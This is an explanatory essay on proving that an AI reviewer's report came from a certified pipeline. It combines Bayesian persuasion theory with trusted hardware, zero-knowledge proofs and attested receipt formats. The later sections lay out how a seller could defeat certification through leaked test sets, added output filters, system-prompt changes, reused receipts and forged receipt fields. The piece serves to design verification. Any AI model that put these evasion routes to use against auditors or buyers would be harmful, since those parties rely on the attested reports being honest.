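# Attesting that an AI report came from a certified pipeline: what it proves and how far it commits the sender

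## Background: reports, information structures and attestation

An attested AI report comes with technical proof of which model produced it, in what configuration and, for some kinds of proof, on what hardware. The proof comes either from a processor that can certify the software it runs or from cryptography. People want such proof when the sender and the reader have conflicting interests. For example, a company selling a product or applying for a licence may have its own AI system write the assessment, and the customer or regulator reading it cannot inspect the company's servers.

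Economics and computer security both help assess what the proof is worth. Economists have a theory of when a self-interested party's report should change anyone's mind. A central idea in that theory is commitment, which means the sender cannot depart from an announced way of reporting after learning the facts or seeing a result. Security engineers have methods for one computer to show another what software it is running. Combining the two fields takes some care, because a proof about software does not by itself tell the reader what a report from that software means.

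### A seller, a buyer and an AI reviewer

Suppose 30% of a seller's products are good and 70% are bad, and a buyer cannot tell which kind a given product is. The seller runs an AI reviewer that reads a file on the product and returns either "pass" or "fail". The buyer buys if the chance that the product is good is at least 50%, which is the right threshold for someone who minds buying a bad product exactly as much as missing a good one. The seller earns the same from every sale, so it wants to sell the product whatever its quality.

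Economists call the seller the sender, the party that deploys the AI and gains if others believe the report. The buyer is the receiver, who reads the report and acts on it. The state is the fact the receiver cares about but cannot observe, here whether the product is good. The information structure is the rule that gives the probability of each report in each state. Kamenica's (2019) survey, *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, lists signal, experiment and data-generating process among its other names. The reviewer's information structure consists of the probability that a good product passes and the probability that a bad one does.

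A single accuracy figure does not determine those two numbers. If 30 of 100 products are good, a lenient reviewer might pass all 30 and also pass 10 of the 70 bad ones. A strict reviewer might fail 10 of the good products and all of the bad ones. Both make ten mistakes, so the seller can truthfully advertise either as 90% accurate. But the chance that a passed product is good is 30 in 40, or 75%, with the lenient reviewer and 100% with the strict one, so a buyer needs to know which reviewer was used to interpret a pass.

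### How much the seller can sell

The example has the same structure as one in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the paper that set out the standard model. In that example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge starts from a 30% chance of guilt. "Guilty" corresponds to "good" in our example, and a conviction corresponds to a sale. Without a report, the buyer never buys, because 30% is below the 50% threshold.

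If the seller can simply type "pass", the report becomes what economists call cheap talk. The seller can send any message in any state, and the choice of message doesn't directly affect the seller's payoff. If the buyer did buy after reading "pass", the seller would type "pass" for every product, the chance of a good product after a pass would still be 30%, and the buyer would be wrong to buy. Different wording doesn't help, because the seller will always choose whichever message sells best. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2024) works through the courtroom version and finds one equilibrium outcome, in which the judge ignores the prosecutor and always acquits. Likewise, the seller here sells nothing, not even the 30 good products.

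A perfect reviewer whose output the seller cannot tamper with does better. It passes the 30 good products and fails the 70 bad ones, so the buyer buys the 30 that pass.

The seller can do better still with a worse reviewer. If the reviewer passes every good product and a fraction q of the bad ones, then by Bayes' rule the chance that a passed product is good is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q). This is at least 50% as long as 0.7q is no more than 0.3, or q is no more than 3/7. At that limit, out of 100 products, 30 good ones and 30 bad ones pass, and 40 bad ones fail. A buyer who knows exactly how the reviewer works gives a passed product a 50% chance of being good and buys it, so the seller sells 60 products.

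No reviewer can get the buyer to buy more than 60% of the products. The buyer's beliefs after the report must average 30% across all products, the same as the buyer's starting belief, and each sale requires a belief of at least 50%. Sales on more than 60% of products would push the average above 30%. By the same reasoning, the maximum is twice the share of good products whenever that share is below a half. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove more generally that a sender with full commitment does at least as well as under any other form of communication, so no attestation scheme could let this seller sell more than 60% of the products.

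| Way of reporting | Products sold per 100 | Chance of good after a pass | Buyer's correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 0 | 30% | 70 |
| Perfect reviewer, committed | 30 | 100% | 100 |
| Reviewer that passes 3/7 of bad products, committed | 60 | 50% | 70 |

The last column shows that the buyer does no better with the committed 3/7 reviewer than with no report. Without a report, the buyer refuses everything and is right about the 70 bad products. With the reviewer, the buyer is right about 30 purchases and 40 refusals, which is also 70. The seller therefore gets the entire gain from commitment. For the buyer, proof that the seller runs this reviewer only makes the 50% belief correct. Whether the buyer ends up better off depends on which reviewer the seller has committed to.

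Two features of the 60% result look fragile. One is the tie, since a buyer whose belief is exactly 50% could just as well refuse. The standard model settles ties in the sender's favour, and Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, construct a variant of the courtroom with two possible sentences where that assumption changes the answer completely. They also show that the assumption is harmless in finite models where every action that is best for the receiver at some belief is the only best action at some other belief. Buying and refusing both meet that condition. In practice the seller would make the reviewer slightly stricter. If it passes 42% of bad products rather than 3/7, the buyer's belief after a pass is 50.5% and sales are still 59.4%.

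The other is randomness. The 3/7 reviewer passes some bad products and fails others for no good reason. More generally, Kamenica and Lin prove that, with finitely many states and actions and for almost all preferences, commitment helps the sender exactly when a committed sender gains from randomizing. If the seller can commit only to rules without chance, the best it can do is the perfect reviewer, with 30 sales. The randomness doesn't have to come from a coin flip. Their example is a school that gives different grades to students who match on everything an employer cares about. An AI reviewer that passes bad products with fluent descriptions and fails those with clumsy ones has the same effect, if 3/7 of the bad products happen to have fluent descriptions and the seller can't rewrite the other descriptions.

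### What commitment is made of

The reviewer fails 40 of every 100 products, and the seller could make a sale on each of these by changing one word of the report. If the buyer expects the seller to do so, the report is cheap talk again. The commitment assumption simply stipulates that the seller won't do this, and anyone who wants to replace it with a proof needs to know exactly what it assumes.

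*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) separates the sender's commitment into three parts: the information structure is public, so the receiver knows exactly which one the sender chose; the sender discloses every result; and the sender cannot invent or misreport results. The paper's own model lets the sender run an unknown number of private tests.

The example shows why each part is needed. If the structure is not public, the seller can secretly replace the 3/7 reviewer with one that passes everything. A pass then gives the buyer no information about the product, even though every result is genuine and reaches the buyer. If the seller need not disclose every result, it can run the reviewer on a bad product until it passes and show only that result. If the seller can fake results, it can report a pass without running the reviewer.

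*Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides the assumption differently. The sender chooses a rule before the game starts, tells the receiver honestly what it is, and then draws its messages from that rule. This makes the timing explicit, which a phrase like "the structure is public" does not. A seller who picks a reviewer after learning that a product is bad will pick one that favours that product, so the buyer needs to know when the seller made the choice as well as what it was. Kamenica points out a partial exception. A school may know its students' abilities before it sets a grading policy and the model still holds, because the student population is large, everyone knows the spread of ability in it, and the policy is public. A seller with thousands of products and one published reviewer for all of them is in a similar position, but a seller with a single product is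 not.

Full disclosure is sometimes unnecessary. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that a weaker set-up leads to the same outcomes as full commitment. In it, the sender publicly chooses an information structure, sees the result in private, and then sends a message that may be vague but must be true. After a fail, the seller could report "fail" or decline to give the result, but could not report "pass". The buyer loses nothing if the seller declines, because a seller with a pass would show it, so the buyer can treat a refusal as a fail. Kamenica later played down the equivalence, arguing that the full-commitment version is closer to the real institution in most applications.

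Attested reports seem to be an exception to that. The available tools can identify what ran and make results hard to forge, but a proof attached to one result does not oblige a seller to hand over another result it dislikes. A builder of such a system can reasonably aim for a public choice of structure plus verifiable results. However, this weaker set-up assumes that there is a single result and that the buyer knows it exists, which no longer holds if the seller can secretly rerun the pipeline.

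A sender can also be partly committed. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (2022) describes a central bank that issues its official report with some probability and otherwise releases whatever message the leader wants. The firm reading the message cannot tell which happened. The probability that the announced information structure determines the report is called credibility, and at 100% the model is the same as Kamenica and Gentzkow's.

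Even a small doubt about the seller's credibility can stop sales. If that credibility is 90%, the seller overrides the reviewer and writes "pass" in one case out of ten. Then 34 bad products in 100 pass instead of 30, the chance that a passed product is good drops to 30 in 64, or about 47%, and the buyer stops buying. The seller can fix this by announcing a stricter reviewer that passes about 36.5% of bad products, so that the reviewer's errors and the seller's overrides together pass 3/7 of them. This works only if the buyer can see that the reviewer is stricter and has some idea how often the seller cheats.

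Kamenica and Gentzkow list several sources of commitment outside cryptography. The law can impose it, as in *Brady v. Maryland*, where the United States Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose evidence favourable to the accused. Schools and rating agencies can publish a scoring rule, and firms can bind themselves by contract or by concern for their reputation. A soft drink maker can run its taste test in public. The registered clinical trial is the example on their list most like an attested AI report. Researchers publicly register the design before they enrol any subjects, and a departure from it invalidates the study. Attestation is meant to get a similar effect from machines, where the receiver has no register to consult and no inspector on site.

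### The pipeline and the proofs

The reviewer in the example is two numbers. A real one is a pipeline, meaning everything that turns inputs into a report:

- the weights, which are the numerical values a model acquires in training
- the serving code, which loads the weights and runs them
- the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model
- retrieval, which fetches documents for the model to read
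- tools that the model can call, such as a web search
- the sampling settings, which govern how much chance enters into the choice of words
- output filters, which block or rewrite an answer before anyone sees it

A change to any of these can change how often bad products pass. Adding a line to the system prompt that tells the model to give products the benefit of the doubt might change that rate, even with the same weights. The context, meaning all the text the model reads before it answers, also matters. It consists of the system prompt, the user's prompt, retrieved documents, tool results and earlier turns of the conversation.

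A pipeline maps a file to a word, so it is only part of an information structure, which maps the product's quality to a word. The other part is how the file depends on the quality, and in the example the seller wrote the file.

A certified pipeline is one that a named party has examined and approved. Engineers use a few tools to show that a report came from such a pipeline.

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a standard procedure computes from a file of any size. The same file always yields the same hash, the slightest edit yields a different one, and if the procedure is sound, nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. A seller can publish the hash of its model's weights to bind itself to those exact weights without revealing them. Cryptographers also call this a commitment, but it commits the seller to a file rather than to a way of reporting, which is what economists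 mean by the word.

A digital signature is a string that the holder of a secret key attaches to a message. Anyone with the matching public key can use the signature to check that the holder signed this message and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the message is true.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a machine in which code runs out of reach of the machine's operator. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, defines a TEE as an environment that provides some level of assurance that outsiders cannot view the data in use, alter the data, or alter the code. These outsiders may include system administrators and the owner of the infrastructure. This matters here because the buyer is worried about the party that operates the server.

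A measurement is a hash of the code and data loaded into a TEE. An attestation is a signed statement of which code ran and on what kind of hardware, and it can be checked remotely. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues name the parties in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document. An attester (the seller's server) produces evidence about itself. A verifier compares the evidence with reference values, the published measurements it expects to find. A relying party (the buyer) acts on the verifier's finding. The buyer's own software may also be the verifier. A root of trust is a party or key that the verifier must trust because nothing further checks it. The usual example is the chip's maker.

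A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows that a model fixed in advance by a cryptographic commitment gives a stated output on a stated input, while keeping the model's weights secret. Because the assurance comes from mathematics, the verifier doesn't have to trust a chip maker for it.

With these tools a seller can issue a receipt, a signed record that ties one output to its input, its model and an attestation. An attested "pass" is then no longer cheap talk but hard evidence, a message that the sender can send only in some states, or at least more easily in some than in others. A measurement is a hash and contains no error rates, so a buyer who checks it learns that a particular reviewer ran, but has to find out elsewhere whether that reviewer passes 3/7 of bad products or all of them. A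 receipt for one run also doesn't show whether the seller made five others. To judge how hard the evidence is, a buyer therefore has to ask whether the proof makes the information structure public, ensures that the seller has disclosed every result, or only rules out a faked one.

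## Certifying the pipeline and measuring its error rates

Asokan, in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, describes hardware attestation as a certificate that something came from software with a certain hash. The certificate identifies the seller's reviewer but doesn't give the reviewer's error rates.

Access to the weights wouldn't reveal the error rates either, because the pass rate on bad products also depends on what the files for those products look like. To find that rate, someone has to run the reviewer on products of known quality and count how many of the bad ones it passes.

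### From a hash to two pass rates

A certifier and a seller could do this as follows.

1. The seller fixes the pipeline. It lists every part that can affect a verdict, from the weights to the output filters, and publishes a hash of the whole list.
2. The certifier collects test products that the seller has not seen, say 200 good and 200 bad, and writes the scoring code that decides what counts as a pass.
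3. Both parties load their material into a TEE, which hashes each item as it arrives.
4. The scoring code runs the reviewer on every file and counts passes separately for good and bad products.
5. The hardware signs a statement that contains the pipeline's hash, the hashes of the test set and scoring code, and the two counts.
6. When the reviewer later judges a real product, the receipt includes the pipeline's hash. The buyer checks that it matches the one in the certificate and uses the certified pass rates to interpret the verdict.

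A model's test result and the proof that it produced a given answer are not much use unless the two are linked. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Laminator* that proving which model produced an output helps only a verifier who knows how good that model is. They propose chaining attestations, so that a shared model hash connects the test result to the individual answer.

The buyer needs to know the reviewer's pass rates on both good products (g) and bad ones (q). If 30% of products are good, the chance that a passed product is good is 0.3g / (0.3g + 0.7q). This is at least 50% when g is at least 7/3 of q. A reviewer that passes 90% of good products can therefore pass at most 38.6% of bad ones before the buyer stops buying.

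### Testing inside trusted hardware

Property attestation extends ordinary attestation from showing that certain software ran to showing that a model or dataset has a certain property. Laminator, Duddu and colleagues' system, does this by running a Python script, called the measurer, inside an Intel SGX enclave (a type of TEE that protects a single application). To attest to a model's accuracy, the enclave signs hashes of the model and test set, along with the score. The verifier keeps a list of approved measurers and the claims each may be used for, because otherwise a seller could write a script that prints 99% and have genuine hardware sign the result.

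Accuracy is the wrong property for our buyer, though, because reviewers with the same accuracy can have very different pass rates. Laminator can attest two separate pass rates instead, since it can attest any property that a Python script can compute.

The attestation itself takes very little time. Duddu and colleagues tested six classifiers with up to 14.7 million parameters, and hashing and signing added at most 0.35% to the time of an accuracy test. The slowest test, on 12,500 film reviews, took about 109 minutes, including 0.14 seconds for the attestation.

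Those models are tiny by current standards, and SGX cannot run large language models at a reasonable speed. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) moved the approach to Intel TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine, and an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor that can attest to its own configuration. Its evaluation attestation covers the model, the tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model reads), the test set, the score and an attestation token from the graphics processor.

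Large datasets caused a problem. They often stay on an ordinary disk while the program reads records from them one at a time, so a dishonest host could show the TEE one dataset for hashing and feed it another during the test. PAL\*M instead hashes each record at the moment of use, together with its position in the dataset, and multiplies the results:

H = h(record 1, position 1) × h(record 2, position 2) × … (mod p)

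Here h is a hash function and p is a 2,048-bit prime. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so the program can read the records in random order and still get the expected H. Replacing or repeating a record, or moving it to another position, changes H.

On three language models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, hashing and attestation took 0.13% to 2.46% of total evaluation time when the test set fit in protected memory, and up to 11.24% when it stayed on disk. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the evaluation with the test set on disk took 8.78 minutes instead of 7.80. The baseline already ran inside the TEE, so these percentages exclude any time the TEE itself adds.

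Laminator assumes that the model's provider also holds the test data, which is awkward if the provider is the party under suspicion. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where the provider won't reveal the weights and the auditor won't reveal the test. An enclave creates a key pair and attests that the public key belongs to it and that it booted the agreed software. Each party checks this, then encrypts its material to that key. The enclave decrypts both, runs the audit in a sandbox so that malicious code in either can't tamper with the measurement, and releases a single aggregate score. An attestation goes into a transparency log that anyone can consult.

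At deployment, a second enclave fetches the audit attestation from the log and shuts down if the model it receives has a different hash. Otherwise, it attaches an attestation to every answer, covering the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. Schnabl and colleagues describe the audit attestation as binding the score, but their pseudocode passes only the hashes of the model and the audit to the signing step and publishes the score separately. A builder who copies the design needs to include the score in the signed data, or the signature won't protect it.

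Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a version of Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves without a graphics processor. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on an ordinary graphics processor. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches a comparison with its price for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Still, a certificate is a one-off expense. If each of our 400 test files took 2,000 tokens, the whole test would cost about $46, although it would take one machine five days at the prototype's 1.84 tokens per second. Schnabl and colleagues expect TEE-capable graphics processors to cut the overhead to as little as five times, and the PAL\*M results suggest that hashing and signing won't be the obstacle.

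### Proving the score with cryptography

A seller can also prove a test score without special hardware. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. The system translates a model into a circuit, a long list of arithmetic constraints. For each test item, it then produces a proof that a model with a given weight hash gives a given output. The seller can publish these proofs together, or produce a further proof that combines them and reveals only a summary such as the accuracy.

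The bundle suits our buyer better because anyone who has it can compute both pass rates. South and colleagues similarly observe that good overall accuracy in face recognition can hide much worse results for some groups. But a competitor could train a copy of the provider's model on the published outputs.

At the time, proving took too much computation to be practical for anything like a modern reviewer. The largest language model tested had 250,000 parameters, and proving a single token took about 46 minutes (2,781 seconds) and required a 219-gigabyte proving key. Even if each verdict were one token long, proving the verdicts on 400 test products one after another would take almost 13 days. Verifying each proof took under three seconds.

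The figures have since improved a great deal. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, with verification in under half a second. These times come from benchmarks of the model's main operations, so a complete proof could take longer. The system also works on a copy of the weights rounded to integers, so a careful buyer would want the deployed reviewer to use the same copy.

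### What 86 passes out of 200 tell the buyer

Suppose the certificate shows that the reviewer passed all 200 good products and 86 of 200 bad ones. The first count leaves little doubt that the reviewer passes nearly all good products, since a reviewer with a true pass rate of 98% would pass all 200 less than 2% of the time. The measured pass rate for bad products, 43%, is much less precise. Its standard error is the square root of 0.43 × 0.57 / 200, or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from 36.1% to 49.9%. Other standard formulas move the ends by a few tenths of a point.

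Treating the pass rate on good products as 100%, the buyer's belief after a pass would be:

| True pass rate on bad products | Chance of good after a pass | Buyer's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 36.1% (lower end) | 54.3% | Buys |
| 43.0% (as measured) | 49.9% | Refuses |
| 49.9% (upper end) | 46.2% | Refuses |

The seller was presumably aiming for the 3/7 reviewer, which would pass 85.7 of the 200 on average. The measured 86 is the closest whole number to that average, but the buyer still refuses. With 85 passes, the belief at the measured rate would be 50.2% and the buyer would buy. If a seller aims for the exact limit, its sales depend on chance variation in the test.

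For a single purchase, a buyer who trusts the test can average over the uncertainty, which gives a result very close to the middle row. But the buyer also has reason to look at the upper end, because the seller may choose which certificate to show. Suppose a seller sends 20 different reviewers to 20 fresh tests, and each reviewer really passes half of all bad products. There is about a 43% chance that at least one reviewer scores 86 or lower. If the seller shows the buyer only that certificate, the measured rate will understate how often the reviewer passes bad products.

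A buyer who insists that the upper end stay below 3/7 would accept at most 72 passes out of 200. A reviewer that really passes 36% of bad products sells 55 products per 100 instead of 60, and would meet the buyer's standard only about half the time, so a prudent seller would make the reviewer stricter still. With 2,000 bad products in the test, the buyer could accept up to 814 passes, or 40.7%, which would allow about 58.5 sales per 100, so a larger test is worth money to the seller as well as the buyer.

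Published audits don't always account for sampling error. Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts per benchmark and reported the scores without confidence intervals. Their enclave model produced toxic output for 12 of 500 prompts (2.4%), which is consistent with a true rate from roughly 1% to 4%. They found 10, 12 and 11 toxic outputs at three levels of compression and suggest that compression might have minimal effect, but these counts are too small to show that.

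### How a genuine certificate can mislead

All of this assumes that the test products resemble those the reviewer will see in use. The earlier reviewer passes a bad product only if its description is fluent, so if 86 of the 200 bad test products have fluent descriptions, its certified rate of passing bad products is 43%. The rate in use can be higher even though the reviewer, its hash and its certificate stay the same. If 60% of the bad products on sale have fluent descriptions, the rate is 60% and the buyer's belief that a passed product is good is about 42%. If the seller polishes every description, all the bad products pass and that belief falls back to 30%.

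The hardware can't detect this, because it has no information about the products on sale. Duddu and colleagues rely on outside certificates for such things: a trusted organisation vouches that a dataset suits a particular use. South and colleagues concede that benchmarks miss many edge cases and uses outside their domain. They suggest that a proved evaluation could include red-teaming, where testers try to make a model misbehave. For our reviewer, the certifier could have a skilled writer describe each bad product as favourably as possible. The resulting pass rate would be closer to what a motivated seller could achieve.

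Scoring rules can also cause a mismatch. Schnabl and colleagues skipped prompts that exceeded the model's context window, which was 4,096 tokens for most tasks. A certificate based on such a test provides no evidence about long files. Their compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, or 57.4% excluding answers the scoring code could not parse. In our example, suppose 20 of the 200 bad products got neither a clear pass nor a clear fail, and the deployed pipeline asks again until it gets a clear result. The relevant rate is then closer to 86 in 180, or 48%.

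A leaked test can do even more damage. If the seller obtains 100 of the 200 bad test products and trains the reviewer to fail them, and the reviewer passes 86 of the other 100, the certificate still shows 86 out of 200. The reviewer's true rate of passing bad products is 86%, and a product that passes has only a 33% chance of being good.

Encrypting the test set to the enclave, as Schnabl and colleagues do, helps as long as the auditor keeps the set secret. Liang and colleagues instead rely on the order of events. The auditor fixes what to measure, the provider commits to its weights, and the auditor then chooses the test items, so the provider can't adapt its model to them. The provider sees the items during the test, though, so the auditor needs new ones for the next version. The same order would work with trusted hardware, where the seller would only need to publish its hash before the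 certifier picks the products.

Finally, the certificate may cover too little of the pipeline. Laminator's model hash identifies a file of weights. If the seller adds a filter that turns one in ten fails into a pass, the pass rate on bad products rises from 43% to 48.7% and the belief that a passing product is good drops to 46.8%, but the weights and their hash stay the same. An extra line in the system prompt could have a similar effect. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) addresses part of this problem with an attestation that binds the model, the fixed system prompt and the input to the output. The certificate should also cover sampling settings. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes that when a model samples its answers at random, proving that it gives a particular answer on a given input requires measuring both the settings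 and the state of the random number generator. For pass rates, the settings are usually enough, unless the seller can choose the random seed and retry until a product passes.

Even the weights of the audited and deployed models can legitimately differ. Schnabl and colleagues let a provider audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, with an attestation that the compressed model derives from the full one. They regard the audit as a valid approximation, but in their own tests the two versions scored 51.4% and 58.9% on MMLU, a gap they attribute to precision and context size. A seller operating close to the 3/7 limit cannot rely on such an approximation.

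Hashing every part closes these gaps, but it also means that any change to the serving code, even a security fix that alters no verdict, gives the pipeline a new hash. The old certificate then no longer applies, and the certifier has to repeat the test or vouch that the change doesn't affect the pass rates.

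## Attesting a report with trusted hardware

The certificate gives the buyer a reviewer's pass rates and the hash of the pipeline those rates describe. When the buyer receives a "pass" for a particular product, the buyer also needs evidence that the "pass" came from this pipeline. Suppose the seller runs the reviewer on a rented server whose CPU and graphics processor (GPU) both support trusted execution.

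### One verdict, from start-up to signature

The process begins with measured boot. As the server loads the reviewer's virtual machine, each piece of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware to the kernel to the program that runs the model. The hashes go into registers that software can extend but not overwrite. Extending a register replaces its value with a hash of the old value and the new component's hash, so the result depends on every component and their order. A seller who loads a modified kernel can't restore the approved value without restarting the machine with the approved kernel.

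Intel TDX has one register for the virtual machine's initial contents and four more for what loads afterwards. AMD's counterpart, SEV-SNP, measures the launch, and a virtual security chip holds the later measurements.

Next, the program inside the TEE generates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory. It passes the public key, or a hash of it, to the processor, which copies it into a small field of the evidence reserved for the program's data. The processor then signs this field, the registers and the security settings with a key whose certificates lead back to Intel or AMD. Anyone who trusts the chip maker can then conclude that a program with these measurements holds the private key.

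The CPU's evidence doesn't cover the GPU, where most of the computation happens. NVIDIA builds a private signing key into each of its recent data-centre GPUs, and the GPU uses it to sign a report on its firmware and configuration. Checking both sets of evidence is called composite attestation. A careful builder has the program in the CPU's TEE check the GPU's report and stop if the check fails. Otherwise a seller might show the buyer a report from one GPU and run the model on another.

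A verifier then examines the evidence for the buyer, who is the relying party in Birkholz and colleagues' architecture. The verifier checks that the signatures trace back to the chip makers, that debugging is off, and that the measurements match the reference values. In our example, the certifier would publish those values alongside the pass rates.

A host that sits between the TEE and the outside world could forward genuine evidence from the TEE while a different program answers the requests. To prevent this, whoever sends a file to the reviewer encrypts it to the public key in the evidence, so only the attested program can read it. Finally, the reviewer reads the file and produces its verdict, and the program signs a receipt that contains hashes of the file and the verdict.

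### Challenging the machine or accepting its token

*Remote Attestation*, a documentation page for the AI company Cohere's encrypted model-hosting service, describes two ways to organise the check, both from Birkholz and colleagues' architecture.

On AMD machines, Cohere uses the background-check model. Its OHTTP proxy, which runs on the customer's own computer, sends the server a nonce, a random number used only once. The server returns evidence freshly generated for that nonce. The proxy checks the CPU evidence against AMD's certificates and uses an NVIDIA service to compare the GPU measurements with NVIDIA's signed reference values. The proxy is the verifier here, and NVIDIA is the only outside verifier the customer relies on.

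On Intel machines, Cohere uses the passport model. The server sends its evidence to Intel Trust Authority, a verification service that Intel operates. If the evidence matches the approved policy, the service issues a signed token with the policy's name and hash, and the server presents this token to the customer's proxy. Otherwise, the service issues no token and the proxy refuses the connection. Tokens last only a few minutes, so the server keeps renewing them. A customer who doubts the service can ask Intel for evidence that its verification software was running unmodified inside SGX enclaves.

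The challenge involves fewer outside parties, but the customer has to run a verifier and be able to reach the server. A token is more portable and easier to check, but the customer has to rely on whoever issued it.

Neither flow fits our buyer well. Cohere's customer sends the prompt and reads the answer, so the same party checks the machine and uses the result. In our example, the seller sends the product file, and the buyer might read the verdict a week later. The token will have expired by then, and a fresh challenge would show only what the server is running at that point.

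### Why start-up evidence doesn't identify an answer

NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. That is enough for deciding whether to send a secret to a machine, but it gives the reader very little assurance about a particular answer.

Suppose the seller starts the certified 3/7 reviewer on attested hardware and runs 100 products through it. The reviewer passes 60 and fails 40. The seller then types "pass" for the 40 failures and attaches the same start-up evidence to all 100 verdicts. The evidence is genuine, but a product marked "pass" has only a 30% chance of being good, the same as with no reviewer.

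The encrypted connection doesn't solve this either. The seller is at one end and holds the session keys, so it could write a false transcript that the buyer couldn't detect. Cohere attaches an attestation certificate to every response, which customers can use to check the policy, CPU, GPU and software. But Cohere doesn't describe the certificate as covering the words of the response, and a third party would need that coverage before relying on a forwarded answer.

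A per-answer receipt closes the gap because the attested key signs the answer. The buyer hashes the word "pass" and checks that the receipt contains that hash. The receipt's signature matches a public key, the hardware's evidence ties that key to a set of measurements, and the certificate ties the approved pipeline to its pass rates. To report one of the 40 failures as a pass, the seller would need a signature from a key that exists only inside the TEE.

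### The fields of a receipt

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a standard format for such receipts. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), not a standard. Tsyrulnikov posted version 02 on 5 July 2026, and it expires on 6 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Like all Internet-Drafts, it carries a warning to cite it only as work in progress.

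A receipt is usually smaller than a kilobyte and has 16 required fields and two optional ones. The buyer's software checks the receipt's outer structure, then the signature, then the format of the fields, and finally whether the receipt meets the buyer's policy, such as naming the model the buyer expects. The software must not interpret any field before the signature check succeeds.

Editing any field of a genuine receipt invalidates its signature. A seller could sign a new receipt with its own key, but that key wouldn't match the one in the hardware's evidence. The table therefore covers the remaining forgeries, in which the seller reuses a genuine receipt or runs a dishonest program inside a genuine TEE.

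| Field | What the forger does | Check that fails |
|---|---|---|
| `response_hash` | Shows "pass" with the receipt for a "fail" | The buyer hashes "pass" and gets a different value |
| `request_hash` | Shows a good product's receipt with a bad product's file | The buyer hashes the file and gets a different value |
| `model_hash` | Runs a more lenient model and reports its hash | Comparison with the hash in the certificate |
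| `model_hash_scheme` (optional) | Names an unknown method of hashing the model | The software rejects all but three defined methods |
| `attestation_doc_hash` | Points to another machine's evidence | That evidence contains a different signing key |
| `enclave_measurements` | Lists approved measurements while running another program | Byte-by-byte comparison with the hardware's evidence |
| `eat_nonce` (optional) | Answers a new challenge with an old receipt | Comparison with the number the buyer sent |
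| `cti`, the receipt's identifier | Submits one receipt twice | The buyer's list of identifiers already seen |
| `iat`, the time of the answer | Presents an old receipt as recent | The buyer's age limit, if the program's clock was right |
| `eat_profile` | Uses a different receipt format | Comparison with a fixed value |
| `security_mode` | Writes "production" on a machine in debug mode | None for this field, but the hardware's evidence shows debug mode |
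| `iss`, `model_id`, `model_version`, `policy_version` | Writes a false name or version | None that a dishonest program couldn't satisfy |
| `sequence_number`, `execution_time_ms`, `memory_peak_mb` | Writes false figures | None |

A more careful forger would run the lenient model but write the certified model's hash in `model_hash`, so that field would pass its check. The buyer can catch this forgery only because an approved program hashes the weights it loads, so a program that reports a false hash must have different measurements. The request and response hashes also depend on the program. Tsyrulnikov points out that they identify two strings of bytes and don't prove that the model produced one from the other. The buyer can conclude that it did only if the program hashes the request it gave the model and the response the model returned.

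If the `enclave_measurements` in the receipt match those in the hardware's evidence, they are real, but they may still be the measurements of a dishonest program. The buyer therefore also has to compare them with the certifier's reference values. On Intel TDX, the registers that identify the application are optional in the receipt, so Tsyrulnikov requires the buyer's software to reject a receipt that omits a register the software needs.

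A one-word verdict creates a small privacy problem, because anyone who obtains a receipt can hash "pass" and "fail" and see which one matches `response_hash`. The program can prevent this by mixing a secret random value into the hash, but the buyer then needs that value to check the receipt.

The format also has no field for sampling settings, which our buyer needs. The seller could fix them in the measured program, or use the option of hashing a list of files that includes the model's configuration. Our buyer also needs evidence about the GPU, but the format covers only the CPU's evidence, and Tsyrulnikov forbids anyone to present a receipt as evidence that the GPU was in its confidential mode.

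Working software lags behind the draft. A demonstration from Tsyrulnikov's company, Cyntrisec, performs the full check only on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. On Intel TDX, including a test on a machine with an NVIDIA H100, each receipt refers to evidence from start-up, while separate evidence attests the signing key. Under the draft's rules, such receipts count only as signed logs and don't establish that the answer came from a TEE. A buyer therefore can't yet use this software to get a fully checked receipt for a reviewer that runs on a GPU.

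This format may not be the one that survives. The IETF draft *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026) lists several related proposals. It also warns that a public key included in a receipt shows only that nobody altered the receipt, so the buyer must learn from another source whose key it is.

### Protecting secrets and identifying the model

Much of the work on trusted hardware for AI has a purpose other than attesting reports. For example, *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, presents a design for keeping users' data and the model's weights secret. It assumes that the model's owner, the user and the cloud provider don't trust one another.

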